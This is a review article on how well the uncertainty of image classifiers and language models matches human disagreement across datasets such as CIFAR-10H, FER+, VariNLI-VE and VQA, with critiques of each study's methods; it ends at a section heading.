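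Small differences in the number of dissenters are largely due to chance. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of dissenting on each of many equally clear photographs. With 51 people, 36% of the photographs would have no dissenters, 37% would have one and 27% would have two or more. No network could predict which photographs would have more dissenters, so including many such photographs lowers the correlation for every network.

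The networks matched people better at the level of whole classes. People disagreed most about deer and cats among the photographs, and about contempt, disgust and fear among the faces. Disagreement between the networks was lower but followed the same order.

### Unanimous networks and divided people

Singh and Pakrashi give more prominence to the images on which all eight networks gave the same answer but people did not, which made up 50.4% of the photographs and 33.5% of the faces. They call this a critical failure because people would see the ambiguity and ask for an expert's opinion, while the networks classified the images confidently.

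For the photographs, however, the difference in group size could produce most of the gap, even if networks and people were equally likely to dissent. An earlier calculation showed that if 98% of people would give an image the same label, eight people would all agree 85% of the time, but 51 people only 36%. The reported rates are close to these, at 83.5% for the eight networks and 35.7% for the people, although the paper does not make this comparison.

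CIFAR-10H participants disagreed with the original label about 5% of the time. If they had done so equally often on every photograph, they would have been unanimous on only 7% of the photographs, so their disagreement must be concentrated on certain ones. This calculation means that the two rates of unanimity can't show that networks and people differ in uncertainty, though it doesn't prove that they are equally uncertain.

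The networks were unanimous on more faces than people were. Group size does not explain the difference, because FER+ has at most ten people per image and there were eight networks. If each person and each network departed from the majority 12% of the time, ten people would be unanimous on 28% of the faces, as they were, and eight networks would be unanimous on 36%. The networks were unanimous on 56.3%, so their top answers vary less than people's, partly because they were all trained on the same majority labels. The networks could also be unanimous without being confident, because a vote records only each network's top answer.

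These counts are more useful for checking whether the networks disagree with one another about the same images that people disagree about. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the reported totals.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Networks divided, where people agreed | 7% | 19% |
| Networks divided, where people divided | 22% | 54% |
| Networks unanimous and people divided, share of all images | 50.4% | 33.5% |
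| The same share if the two were unrelated | 53.8% | 40.5% |
| The lowest share possible with the same totals | 47.9% | 28.2% |

The networks were about three times as likely to disagree about an image if people had disagreed about it. But even if the networks had disagreed only about such images, 47.9% of the photographs would still have counted as failures. On both datasets, the reported share of failures is a little over halfway from the value expected by chance to the lowest possible value. The two datasets' headline percentages differ mainly because the overall rates of unanimity differ.

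Singh and Pakrashi also tested a confidence threshold of 0.95, which a developer might use to decide which images a person should check. The networks' average confidence exceeded 0.95 on 84% of the photographs and 49% of the faces. Human entropy on those images still averaged 0.057 for photographs and 0.156 for faces, so Singh and Pakrashi conclude that a threshold removes little of the ambiguity. However, the overall averages imply that human entropy on the remaining images was two to three times as high, at about 0.17 for photographs and 0.33 for faces. The threshold would therefore have sent a person images that were more contentious on average, though it would also have let many contentious faces through.

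Disagreement between networks was a better guide to mistakes, meaning answers that differed from people's majority label. Among faces that people labeled differently, the networks' most common answer was wrong for 9% of faces when the networks were unanimous and 36% when they were not. A developer could therefore use the networks' disagreement to help catch errors, even though it misses many images that people disagree about.

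The paper's practical advice is to check a model's uncertainty against several people's labels before relying on it. The correlations support this advice better than the unanimity counts do.

### Does the method of measuring uncertainty matter?

The weak correlations might come from using raw output probabilities, which are often overconfident. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, compared six methods on three datasets. They trained ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10H and for CIFAR-10N, another set of human labels for CIFAR-10 photographs. The third dataset, ImageNet-16H, has 4,800 photographs in 16 classes, with noise added to make them harder to recognise. For this one, they trained a ResNet-50 on the clean originals and tested it on the noisy versions. They report roughly four to six judgments per image for CIFAR-10N and ImageNet-16H,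 far fewer than for CIFAR-10H.

The table gives the Pearson correlations between model entropy and human entropy. Unlike Spearman correlations, these depend on the values and not only their order.

| Method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.34 |
| Several networks, averaged | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| EUAT, which trains a network to be uncertain when it is wrong | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
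| CALS, which adjusts calibration for each class during training | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| Isotonic regression, which rescales confidence after training | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.35 |
| DEUP, which predicts errors due to missing knowledge | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

Five of the methods gave nearly the same results on each dataset. DEUP did much worse, but it is designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which need not be high when people disagree. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found similar results with a wider range of methods, almost all of which had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of human labels. The main exception, the Mahalanobis method, was uncorrelated with it, which the researchers count as a strength because the method is meant to detect unfamiliar images. The method used to measure a network's uncertainty therefore seems to matter less than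 how the network was trained.

Mendes and colleagues found weak but statistically significant correlations between human and model uncertainty on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, so their conclusion that there is no clear correlation is too strong. Their near-zero correlations on CIFAR-10N are also suspicious. Having few annotators lowers a correlation, but to reduce it from 0.22 to 0.005, the human entropies would need a reliability of about 0.0005, making them almost pure noise. Something else probably contributed, such as a mismatch between images and labels or a difference in how people produced the labels.

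When they sorted images by difficulty, the correlation for all six methods on both CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H was lowest on images that people classified correctly and the network did not. It never exceeded 0.10 there. This pattern appears in their figures, although they reported finding no consistent one. What makes these images hard for the network doesn't make them hard for people, so its uncertainty about them has little to do with human doubt. The comparison is rough, because sorting the images also narrows the range of entropies within each group.

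### Training on human answers

If hard labels hide disagreement, training on people's answers should help. Peterson and colleagues tested this in 2019 with networks already trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. They trained the networks further in several ways, then measured cross-entropy (lower is better) against people's answers on held-out CIFAR-10H photographs.

| Further training | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
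|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Hard labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| One soft label for each class | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| A soft label for each photograph | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| One person's answer, drawn at random | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Soft labels for whole classes produced about two-thirds to four-fifths of the total improvement. These labels record, for example, that people sometimes mistake cats for dogs, but not which cats. Labels for individual photographs, which show which images are ambiguous, produced the rest. Drawing one person's answer at random worked about as well as using the full soft label, as it did when Tao and colleagues chose a temperature.

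Compared with the networks trained on hard labels, those trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Their second choice also matched people's second choice about 5% more often.

Collins and colleagues trained networks from scratch on about 7,000 photographs, replacing the hard labels of only 900, and found that even uninformative soft labels helped. Cross-entropy on 3,000 held-out CIFAR-10H photographs was 2.03 with hard labels throughout, 1.37 with CIFAR-10S labels and 1.33 with CIFAR-10H labels. Uniform labels, which contain no information about the photograph, reduced it to 1.60, achieving about 60% of the improvement that CIFAR-10H labels did.

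This experiment also provides some evidence that networks learn more than the habits of one group of annotators. Different people labelled CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-10H, in different formats, but networks trained on CIFAR-10S still predicted the CIFAR-10H answers clearly better than networks trained on uniform labels. Training on one person's probabilities at a time, instead of the average of the six CIFAR-10S answers, reduced cross-entropy further, from 1.37 to 1.28.

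A network can improve its cross-entropy by becoming less certain overall, but its correlation with human entropy rises only if its uncertainty shifts towards the images people find more ambiguous. Mendes and colleagues found that training on soft labels raised this correlation from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.34 to 0.47 on ImageNet-16H. The first increase is close to the one Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured on held-out photographs. Networks therefore learn something from human labels about which images are ambiguous, but most of the variation in human entropy remains unexplained.

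### From 0.08 to 0.74 on generated digits

Wei and colleagues report a far larger improvement on variMNIST, their set of digits generated on classifiers' decision boundaries. They fine-tuned five classifiers on an equal mixture of ordinary MNIST digits and variMNIST digits paired with people's answers, keeping 20% of the data for validation. For one, a small VGG network, the Spearman correlation between model and human entropy rose from 0.08 to 0.74. The classifiers' accuracy in predicting people's answers to variMNIST digits also rose by about 20 percentage points, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits.

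VGG's correlation with human entropy started at only 0.08 partly because of how the researchers made the images. VGG was one of the classifiers they used to generate and filter the images, and it was involved in about 30% of the final set. The filter required VGG to be almost evenly divided on 1,996 of these images and very confident on the other 3,987, so its entropy on them was largely fixed before anyone saw them. The correlation might have been much higher on ordinary digits, so the increase probably overstates how much an ordinary classifier could gain.

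The final correlation of 0.74 is still impressive, because the noise from having only about six answers per image should have lowered it.

The result shows that a network can learn where these 246 people disagree about this kind of generated image, but it is less certain to hold for other digits. The same people labelled the training and validation images, which came from the same generator, five classifiers and pairs of digits. People often disagreed about images generated from 1 and 7 but rarely about those from 1 and 8. A network could therefore predict much of the disagreement by recognising which pair an image came from, without learning what makes an ordinary handwritten 7 look like a 1.

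A second experiment was a harder test because it used new images made after the training. Eighteen people each labelled 500 digits, and Wei and colleagues trained a separate network on each person's answers. They then used two people's networks to generate about 180 digits that the two should read differently. The pair chose the two intended digits only about 3 percentage points more often than for the original images. When they did, however, each person was about 12 percentage points more likely to choose the digit their own network predicted. The networks had learned some real differences between individuals, but these images also came from the same kind of generator.

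The digit testbed of Pavlovic and colleagues would be a useful next test for the VGG network because it includes real handwriting and its annotators answered a different question. If the network's entropy correlated strongly with human entropy there too, the network would probably have learned something general about ambiguous digits. The photograph studies leave a similar gap. Peterson and colleagues found that training on human labels reduced cross-entropy against hard labels from 2.9 to 1.8 on less typical pictures. The networks were evidently less overconfident on unfamiliar images, but this does not show that they were uncertain about the right ones.

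### Other training objectives and larger models

Human labels may not be the only way to make a network's uncertainty more like people's. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels but gave them two tasks. One was to classify the image, and the other was to learn which images are likely to occur at all. The networks maximised

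L = αcL_G + (1 − α)L_D

where L_D measures classification, L_G measures how well the network models the images, and c keeps the two on a similar scale. The researchers varied α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and trained three networks at each value. The networks with α = 0.8 came closest to people's answers on CIFAR-10H, measured by cross-entropy. The researchers suggest that people find an image ambiguous when it is unlike most natural images, which the second task teaches a network to recognise.

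That explanation is plausible, but a network that became less certain about every image could also have a lower cross-entropy. Comparing the mixed networks with an ordinary classifier softened by temperature scaling, or reporting a correlation with human entropy, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Chang Ortega and colleagues also give 0.55 nats, the cross-entropy between independent groups of people, as the human ceiling. Networks can achieve lower (better) scores. PyramidNet scored 0.54 in 2019 before any training on human answers, and 0.28 afterwards. Based on the average human entropy reported by Singh and Pakrashi, a model that reproduced people's vote shares exactly would score about 0.17.

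All of these networks are small by current standards, and there is less evidence on large vision models. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared many networks on a task in which people choose the odd one out of three objects. Every network made more mistakes when people were less sure of the answer. When people were nearly certain, networks trained on the standard ImageNet collections were still wrong 10% to 30% of the time, but several larger models, including versions of CLIP, were almost never wrong. Large models may therefore make fewer mistakes on cases that people find easy. The study did not measure the models' confidence, so it does not show whether they are uncertain when people are.

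Wei and colleagues also tried their method on generated pictures of animals, using CLIP with one added layer. Training only that layer on people's answers improved the model's predictions by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 20 for digits. The smaller gain could mean that natural images are harder to learn from, or that training one layer is not enough. The 13 larger models tested by Riedler and colleagues process text as well as images, so their results also depend on how the auditor words the question.

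## What audits of language and vision-language models have found

Most audits of language models have found that the models' uncertainty rises with people's, but only weakly. These results are harder to interpret than those for image classifiers, because different ways of measuring a language model's uncertainty can give very different values for the same answer.

### The same people judging text and images

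Riedler and colleagues built VariNLI-VE, a testbed of 225 items, to find out whether people disagree less when they can see a scene than when they read about it. Each item combines a statement, such as one that a dog is happy, with a photograph and its caption. Five people read the caption and decided whether the statement was definitely true, definitely false or neither. Later, the same five judged the statement against the photograph. This produced 2,250 answers, each with a one-sentence explanation and a confidence rating from 1 to 6.

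People still disagreed when they saw the photographs. Average entropy was 0.47 bits with captions and 0.54 with photographs, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Disagreement fell on 63 items but rose on 85. For example, all five people thought the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog" left open whether a hunter was posing with his dog. When they saw the photograph, two still thought it was unclear, two said the man was clearly not posing, and one accepted that he was.

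People remained fairly confident even when they disagreed:

| How the five people divided | Average confidence with captions | Average confidence with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5.39 | 5.41 |
| 4–1 | 4.94 | 5.00 |
| 3–2 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| 3–1–1 | 4.82 | 4.69 |
| 2–2–1 | 4.75 | 4.62 |

Although the last two rows cover only 4 to 11 items each, confidence was clearly highest when everyone agreed, and it never fell much below 4.7 out of 6. The item about the happy dog suggests why people stayed confident even when they disagreed. Three people said neither the caption nor the photograph could show whether the dog was happy, while two took its playing as proof, and all five kept their labels after seeing the photograph. They disagreed about what counts as evidence of a dog's mood, and someone can hold either view without much doubt.

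In about half of cases, people changed their label between the caption and the photograph. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency of the kind that Abercrombie and colleagues measured, but nobody judged the same version twice, so its extent is unknown. The explanations provide some evidence, because a changed label nearly always came with a different reason. In 157 of the 850 classified pairs of answers, people kept their label but gave a different reason, a change that the labels alone don't show.

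The items are not typical of language tasks. All of their captions were originally labeled "neither", and the researchers chose the items so that earlier labels for the photographs divided evenly among the three classes. Most of the 21 annotators were students, and three had co-written the paper, but excluding those three people's answers did not change the main findings.

### Thirteen models on the same items

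Riedler and colleagues tested 13 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, InternVL3.5, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, Molmo 2 and Qwen3-VL families. The median Spearman correlation between the entropy of the models' answer-letter probabilities and human uncertainty was 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photographs. With 225 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.13 to be statistically significant, so many of the photograph results are hard to distinguish from chance.

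The medians probably combine two kinds of human uncertainty. The researchers correlated the entropy of each of 13 models with people's label entropy and with their lack of confidence, giving 26 correlations. They report 88% of correlations as significant for captions and 54% for photographs, which correspond to 23 and 14 out of 26. Separate medians would be more informative, since people on this testbed often disagreed while feeling sure.

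Having only five annotators also weakens the correlations. Kohli's results for another language dataset suggest that entropy computed from five votes has a reliability of perhaps 0.3. If that applied here, the true correlations would be roughly 0.43 and 0.27. These estimates are rough because the items differ and the medians include confidence ratings. But this noise should affect captions and photographs about equally, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse on photographs.

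A more likely explanation is that the models misread the photographs. They chose people's majority label for 70% to 91% of the captions but only 45% to 62% of the photographs. Their accuracy was especially low, from 4% to 42%, when a photograph contradicted a statement, and a model that misses the contradicting detail can't be uncertain about how to interpret it.

The total variation distance between the models' distributions and people's followed a similar pattern, ranging from 0.19 to 0.34 for captions and from 0.39 to 0.56 for photographs. A model that always gave each label a probability of one third would score 0.50 on the photographs, so Gemma-3-4B, at 0.56, did worse than a model that ignored the image would.

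Models of similar accuracy differed widely in their average uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, entropy for captions averaged 0.01 for Gemma-3-27B, which was 83% accurate, and 0.51 for LLaVA-OneVision-4B, which was 85% accurate. People averaged about 0.30. For photographs, people averaged 0.34 and three models came within 0.01 of that, but those models' distributions were still about 0.4 away from people's because their uncertainty was often on the wrong items or the wrong labels.

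### Polls, quizzes and reading tests

*Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) found much higher correlations using opinion polls. It measured human uncertainty as the entropy of the public's answers to 2,998 multiple-choice questions from American surveys. It tested five models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each in two versions. Several measures of model entropy, including entropy over the answer letters and over the whole vocabulary, had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.5 with human entropy for every model.

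This is surprising because the models barely predicted the answers themselves. They chose the public's most popular option for 27% to 43% of the questions; guessing would have achieved about 26.5%. Their ranking of the options was close to random. The number of options offers a simpler explanation than the possibility that the models knew a question was divisive without knowing which side was more popular.

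The number of options varied across questions, with an average of 3.77. A model that ignored the question and gave every option the same probability would have an entropy of 1 bit on two-option questions and 2 bits on four-option questions. Its entropy would correlate with human entropy only because people's answers also spread out more when there are more options. The paper describes no correction for this. Comparing only questions with the same number of options would show how much of the correlation remains.

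In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, a larger study with some of the necessary controls, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Two of the datasets always offer four options. For the dataset in which the number of options varies, the researchers divided human entropy by its maximum.

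| Task | Questions | Measure of human uncertainty | Correlation with model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions in the style of a game show | 8,724 | Entropy of answers | Consistent but very weak |
| Reading comprehension | 504 | Entropy of answers | Found in only some models |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 421 | Entropy of answers | Strongest of the five |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 421 | Response time | Found in only some models |
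| General knowledge, open answers | 421 | Response time | Almost none |

The correlation was very weak on the opinion questions, which are the closest match to the polls. This fits the idea that the number of options inflated the earlier result, although the questions and prompts also differed. Overall, the 2026 study describes the relationship as weak to moderate, with no consistent advantage for larger models.

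The match with people seems to disappear in the last row, where models have to write their own answers, but this may be because the human measure also changed. For open answers the researchers had only response times, which already matched the models poorly on multiple-choice questions. A fairer test would collect open answers from many people and measure how much they vary.

The study also concludes that the models tended to be better calibrated than people on the general-knowledge questions. That comparison is unsound because the researchers calculated the two errors differently. For people, they measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on each question and averaged the gaps. For models, they first grouped questions into bins, which lets errors cancel. Suppose people are 70% confident on each of two questions, and 50% get the first right and 90% the second. The average gap is 20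 percentage points, but it falls to zero if both questions are in one bin.

### Instruction tuning and reasoning

Developers usually train a language model on large amounts of text, then use instruction tuning to make it follow requests. The 2026 study compared 15 pairs of models (30 in total), each with one version from before this tuning and one from after. On the general-knowledge questions, the tuned versions' uncertainty matched people's less well on nearly every measure, and their calibration was often worse too.

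Tuning often makes a model's probabilities more extreme. That could explain the poorer calibration, but it does not easily explain the weaker match with people, because making every prediction more extreme would leave most questions in nearly the same order of uncertainty. Tuning therefore seems to have changed which questions the models were uncertain about. The auditors used the same questions and measures for both versions, so how uncertainty was measured is not an obvious cause, although the tuned models received their prompts in a chat format.

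In the 2025 study of polls, by contrast, the tuned version chose the public's favourite answer more often in all five pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 36% to 43%. Tuning may therefore make a model better at giving the popular answer and worse at recognising when opinion is divided. An audit that scored only the majority label would count the change as an improvement.

Training models to reason may have a similar effect. Developers commonly do this by rewarding a model when a program verifies that its final answer is correct. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that this kind of reasoning significantly worsened predictions of disagreement on items where people's labels varied most. The models were also better at predicting the majority label than the proportion of people who would disagree. One plausible reason is that the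 training rewards a single correct answer, while predicting disagreement requires a model to consider several.

Training on people's disagreement can help models match it, at least when the models are smaller. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, used tweets, Reddit posts and arguments that people had labelled for the moral ideas or values expressed in them. RoBERTa matched the annotators' disagreement better when it was trained on the distribution of their labels than when it was trained on majority votes, and it also outperformed Flan-T5, a larger model. The same features of a text, such as its complexity and emotional tone, tended to increase both people's disagreement and the uncertainty of models trained to match it. However, the measured features explained only 3% to 18% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the dataset.

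### Questions about photographs

Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, studied models that answer questions about photographs, such as what colour an object is. They used VQA 2.0, a dataset in which ten people answered each question and rated their confidence as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers converted these ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0.01, and divided the questions into three equal groups by average confidence. The groups therefore reflect individual doubt more directly than disagreement, though disagreement rose with doubt, from about three different answers per question in the most confident group to nearly five in the least confident.

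The table shows the results for BEiT3, the more accurate of the two models they tested, on 3,248 questions.

| People's confidence | Accuracy | Total variation distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 92% | 0.455 |
| Medium | 85% | 0.437 |
| Low | 76% | 0.416 |

When people were unsure, BEiT3 was less accurate, but its probabilities were slightly closer to theirs. LXMERT, an older model, showed the same pattern. Lan and colleagues suggest that a wider spread of human answers helps the models account for several possibilities instead of one.

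The way they built the reference distribution is a more likely cause. They appear to have weighted each distinct answer by the average confidence of the people who gave it, regardless of how many people gave it. In their four-person example, two people answer "blue and gray", one fully confident and the other half confident, while one fully confident person answers "blue". The reference gives 0.27 to "blue and gray" and 0.36 to "blue", although twice as many people chose "blue and gray".

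This flattens the distribution most when people are confident. If eight people answer "green", one "yellow" and one "blue", all with full confidence, the reference gives each colour a third. A model that predicted the vote shares perfectly, at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, would get a distance of 0.467, slightly worse than BEiT3's average for the most confident group. The results therefore can't show that models match people better when people are unsure. Recomputing the distances from vote shares, which the original dataset makes possible, would settle the question.

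### Changing the measurement but not the model

Lan and colleagues also rescaled the models' probabilities with different temperatures, which showed that the measured distance between a model and people can depend on the temperature chosen. BEiT3's distance was 0.436 at the normal temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.6 gave the lowest calibration error against correct answers but increased the distance to 0.488. A temperature of 2.0, chosen to match the human distributions, reduced it to 0.340.

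That range of 0.148 is far larger than the original difference of 0.012 between BEiT3 and LXMERT. Raising the temperature to 2.0 reduced LXMERT's distance from 0.448 to 0.354. Some of this benefit is probably artificial because the reference distributions are too flat. Even so, an auditor who compared two models at different temperatures could easily mistake the effect of the settings for a difference in how well the models understand people. The large gaps in average entropy between the 13 models on VariNLI-VE may also partly reflect temperature, which Riedler and colleagues did not adjust.

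In a 2026 study, Moore and colleagues used a model's internal activations, rather than its output, to predict human uncertainty. They recorded the activations as the model finished processing each general-knowledge question, then trained a separate linear regression, known as a probe, for each layer and tested it on questions it had not seen. For Gemma 2 9B, the best probe's predictions correlated with people's entropy at about 0.6, while the best measure based on output probabilities reached 0.32. Across the models, predictions of people's entropy usually improved in the middle and later layers, but predictions of response time changed little from layer to layer.

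The model evidently holds information that its output probabilities don't express about which questions divide people. But the comparison favours the probe, because the researchers fitted it to human data and picked its best layer after seeing the results, while they used the output measures as they were. The activations also represent the question's content, so a probe could learn, for instance, that older adults disagree more about pop music than about geography, even if the model wasn't uncertain about pop music. Training a similar regression on a simple numerical summary of each question's text would show how much a probe can predict without any uncertainty in the model.

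These examples suggest a way to tell whether a difference comes from the model or from how its uncertainty was measured. If a result changes when the auditor changes only the temperature or the measure, the difference comes from the measurement. If it changes between two versions of a model under the same measures, as it did with instruction tuning, the difference more likely comes from the model. The weak correlations on VariNLI-VE are harder to attribute, because Riedler and colleagues found them with both entropy and conformal set size but calculated both from the same answer-letter probabilities.

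### Phrases such as "very likely"

Most users read a model's words without ever seeing its probabilities, and they may take a phrase such as "very likely" to mean what it would mean from another person. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 such phrases from psychological studies in which people had translated them into probabilities. Each phrase's value came from an average of 336 ratings. People put "very likely" at 0.853, "likely" at 0.655 and "possible" at 0.464.

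To find values for models, the researchers gave the models the list of phrases, told them to use some in their answers, and checked which answers were right. They then fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers predicted correctness as well as possible. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on a set of science questions.

| Phrase | Value for people | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
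| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Confident | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

Duan and colleagues' numbers for GPT-4o measure how often its "very likely" answers were right. They don't support the paper's conclusion that the model assigns a low probability to the phrase. A doctor whose "very likely" diagnoses are correct a third of the time is overconfident, but may still understand what the phrase means.

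The fitted values probably aren't probabilities either. If they were, the 0.000 for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o was almost never right when it used the word, which is hard to believe. All the GPT-4o values in the paper's table are multiples of 1/31, running from 0 to 1. Fitting values to two decimal places and then stretching their range from 0.31 to 1 would produce this pattern, and the paper describes stretching uncertainty scores this way before computing calibration. If these values were stretched too, the 0.355 means only that "very likely" ranked about a third of the way from the lowest phrase to the highest, and it isn't comparable with people's 0.853.

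The order of the phrases is more informative. People treat "very likely" as much stronger than "I think", but for GPT-4o the fitted value was higher for "I think". A reader who trusted the "very likely" answers more would apparently have been misled. But some phrases may have occurred too rarely to give a stable order, and telling the model to use phrases from a list may have produced hedges it would not otherwise have written. A direct test would count how often answers containing "very likely" were right when the model chose the phrase freely.

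People's values still helped somewhat to distinguish the models' right answers from their wrong ones. Duan and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With people's values, AUROC was above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, at 0.41, which rose to about 0.6 with fitted values. Values fitted to one model also worked reasonably well on others, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.72 on the science questions. The models therefore seem to use these phrases in similar ways, so a correction learned from one could help readers of another.

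### Unclear references in a shared puzzle

In conversation, a model can also express doubt by asking a question. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies this with a puzzle in which a person describes pieces and a model has to place them. Only the person sees the target pattern of four pieces, and only the model sees the 24 pieces available. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and several are pink, the model should be uncertain.

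The researchers compared three readings of GPT-4.1's confidence on the same 554 placements, of which 53% were correct.

| Reading | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen piece in the output | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.644 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.53 | 0.157 | 0.623 |
| Probabilities the model stated when asked separately | 0.55 | 0.152 | 0.648 |

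GPT-4.1 looks extremely overconfident when judged by its raw probabilities, but its average confidence was almost exactly right when judged by the probabilities it stated. However, temperature scaling of the raw probabilities reduced the calibration error nearly as much, and the differences in AUROC were not statistically significant. Stated probabilities are therefore more convenient but not clearly better. They don't require placements with known answers to choose a temperature, and they work for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whose output probabilities the researchers could not obtain.

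They next used stated probabilities to test whether all three models became more uncertain as instructions became vaguer. They rewrote the instructions at four levels, from very specific to vague. With each step toward vaguer instructions, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points and its entropy rose by 0.31 nats. Entropy rose by about 0.5 nats per step for the two newer models, which also more often declined to place a piece.

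Adding similar-looking pieces to the board lowered accuracy by 12 to 25 points per step but raised entropy by only 0.05 to 0.19 nats. The models often moved most of their probability to one of the similar pieces instead of dividing it among them. When a board of similar pieces replaced one of distinct pieces, the most probable piece changed on 38% of turns with images, and on 79% of those turns the new one was a lookalike. The problem seems to lie in the models rather than in how their uncertainty was measured, because the same method did detect the effect of vague instructions. But stated probabilities were the only measure available for all three models, and another measure might have revealed some of the missing uncertainty.

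The models seldom asked for clarification. When shown images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%, so asking did not become steadily more common in newer models. GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns where the model in the original game had chosen the wrong piece (22% compared with 11%), so its questions were at least partly well aimed. This difference disappeared when the researchers described the board in words instead of showing it.

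### How people respond to a model's doubt

Poelitz and colleagues also showed 210 people in Britain recordings of the puzzle and asked whether they would accept each placement. The participants' answers show how much a partner depends on being told when the model is uncertain. The answers are not a reference for how uncertain the model should have been, because the participants judged its messages rather than the puzzle pieces.

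Each person saw one of five versions of the same turns:

| Version | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description plus hedges on some wrong placements only | 74% | 36% |
| Description plus hedges when the model's entropy was high | 60% | 50% |
| Original message with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

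People could not tell right placements from wrong ones with the original messages. A precise description helped considerably, even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Hedges helped further when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put them, which no working system could do.

Hedges based on the model's own entropy did not help in the same way. Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good, but the differences from the version with descriptions alone were not statistically significant. The test was also unusually hard, because 64% of placements on the selected turns were wrong and the model's stated probabilities were no better than chance at identifying them (AUROC 0.5). Of the placements that received a hedge, 69% were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% expected from random selection.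 Hedges based on the same probabilities might have done better on the full set of turns, where the AUROC was 0.648.

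## What a testbed can and cannot establish

A poor score on a testbed shows only that one model's probabilities differ from one group's answers on one set of items. Researchers usually want to conclude more, and each stronger conclusion needs evidence beyond the score.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This model differs from these annotators on these items | Enough votes and items to rule out chance |
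| A particular kind of training label caused the difference | Copies of the model that differ only in their training labels |
| The model represents ambiguity as people do | A match that holds on new items, including some designed to expose shortcuts |
| People can rely on the model's uncertainty | Records of errors and decisions in the setting where they will use it |

Most audits of finished models support only the weakest conclusion. They can't show what caused a difference between two models, because the models usually differ in size, data and training method at once. Pavlovic and colleagues could say more about causes because they changed only the labels, although they did not test uniformly softened labels.

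### Two models with the same score

A model can match people on every item of a testbed for the wrong reason. Suppose people decide between 4 and 9 by looking at the gap at the top of the digit. A wide gap makes everyone see a 4, and a narrow one splits them 60 to 40. Suppose also that the generator drew the ambiguous digits with fainter strokes. Model A has learned to use the gap, while model B has learned to use the faintness of the strokes. The table shows the probabilities of a 4 and a 9.

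| Image | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testbed: wide gap, dark strokes | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| Testbed: narrow gap, faint strokes | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| New: wide gap, faint strokes | 100/0 | 100/0 | 60/40 |
| New: narrow gap, dark strokes | 60/40 | 60/40 | 100/0 |

The two models give identical outputs on the testbed, so no score computed there can distinguish them, even if the researchers add more annotators or images. On the new images, model B's total variation distance from people rises from 0 to 0.40. It gives an uncertain prediction for an obvious 4 written with a dry pen and a confident one for a digit that people disagree about.

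To find model B, researchers need images that have the shortcut without the real cause of people's doubt, or the cause without the shortcut. They can make these by changing one feature at a time and asking people about the result. An easier check is to test a model on ambiguous images from a different source, because a shortcut that works for one generator may fail for another. Testing the networks trained on real handwriting with the decoded blends, and those trained on the blends with real handwriting, would show whether they had learned something about digits in general.

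A model that passes such tests may still be uncertain for different reasons than people are. Passing only makes the match harder to explain in other ways.

### Why a good match may not warn of mistakes

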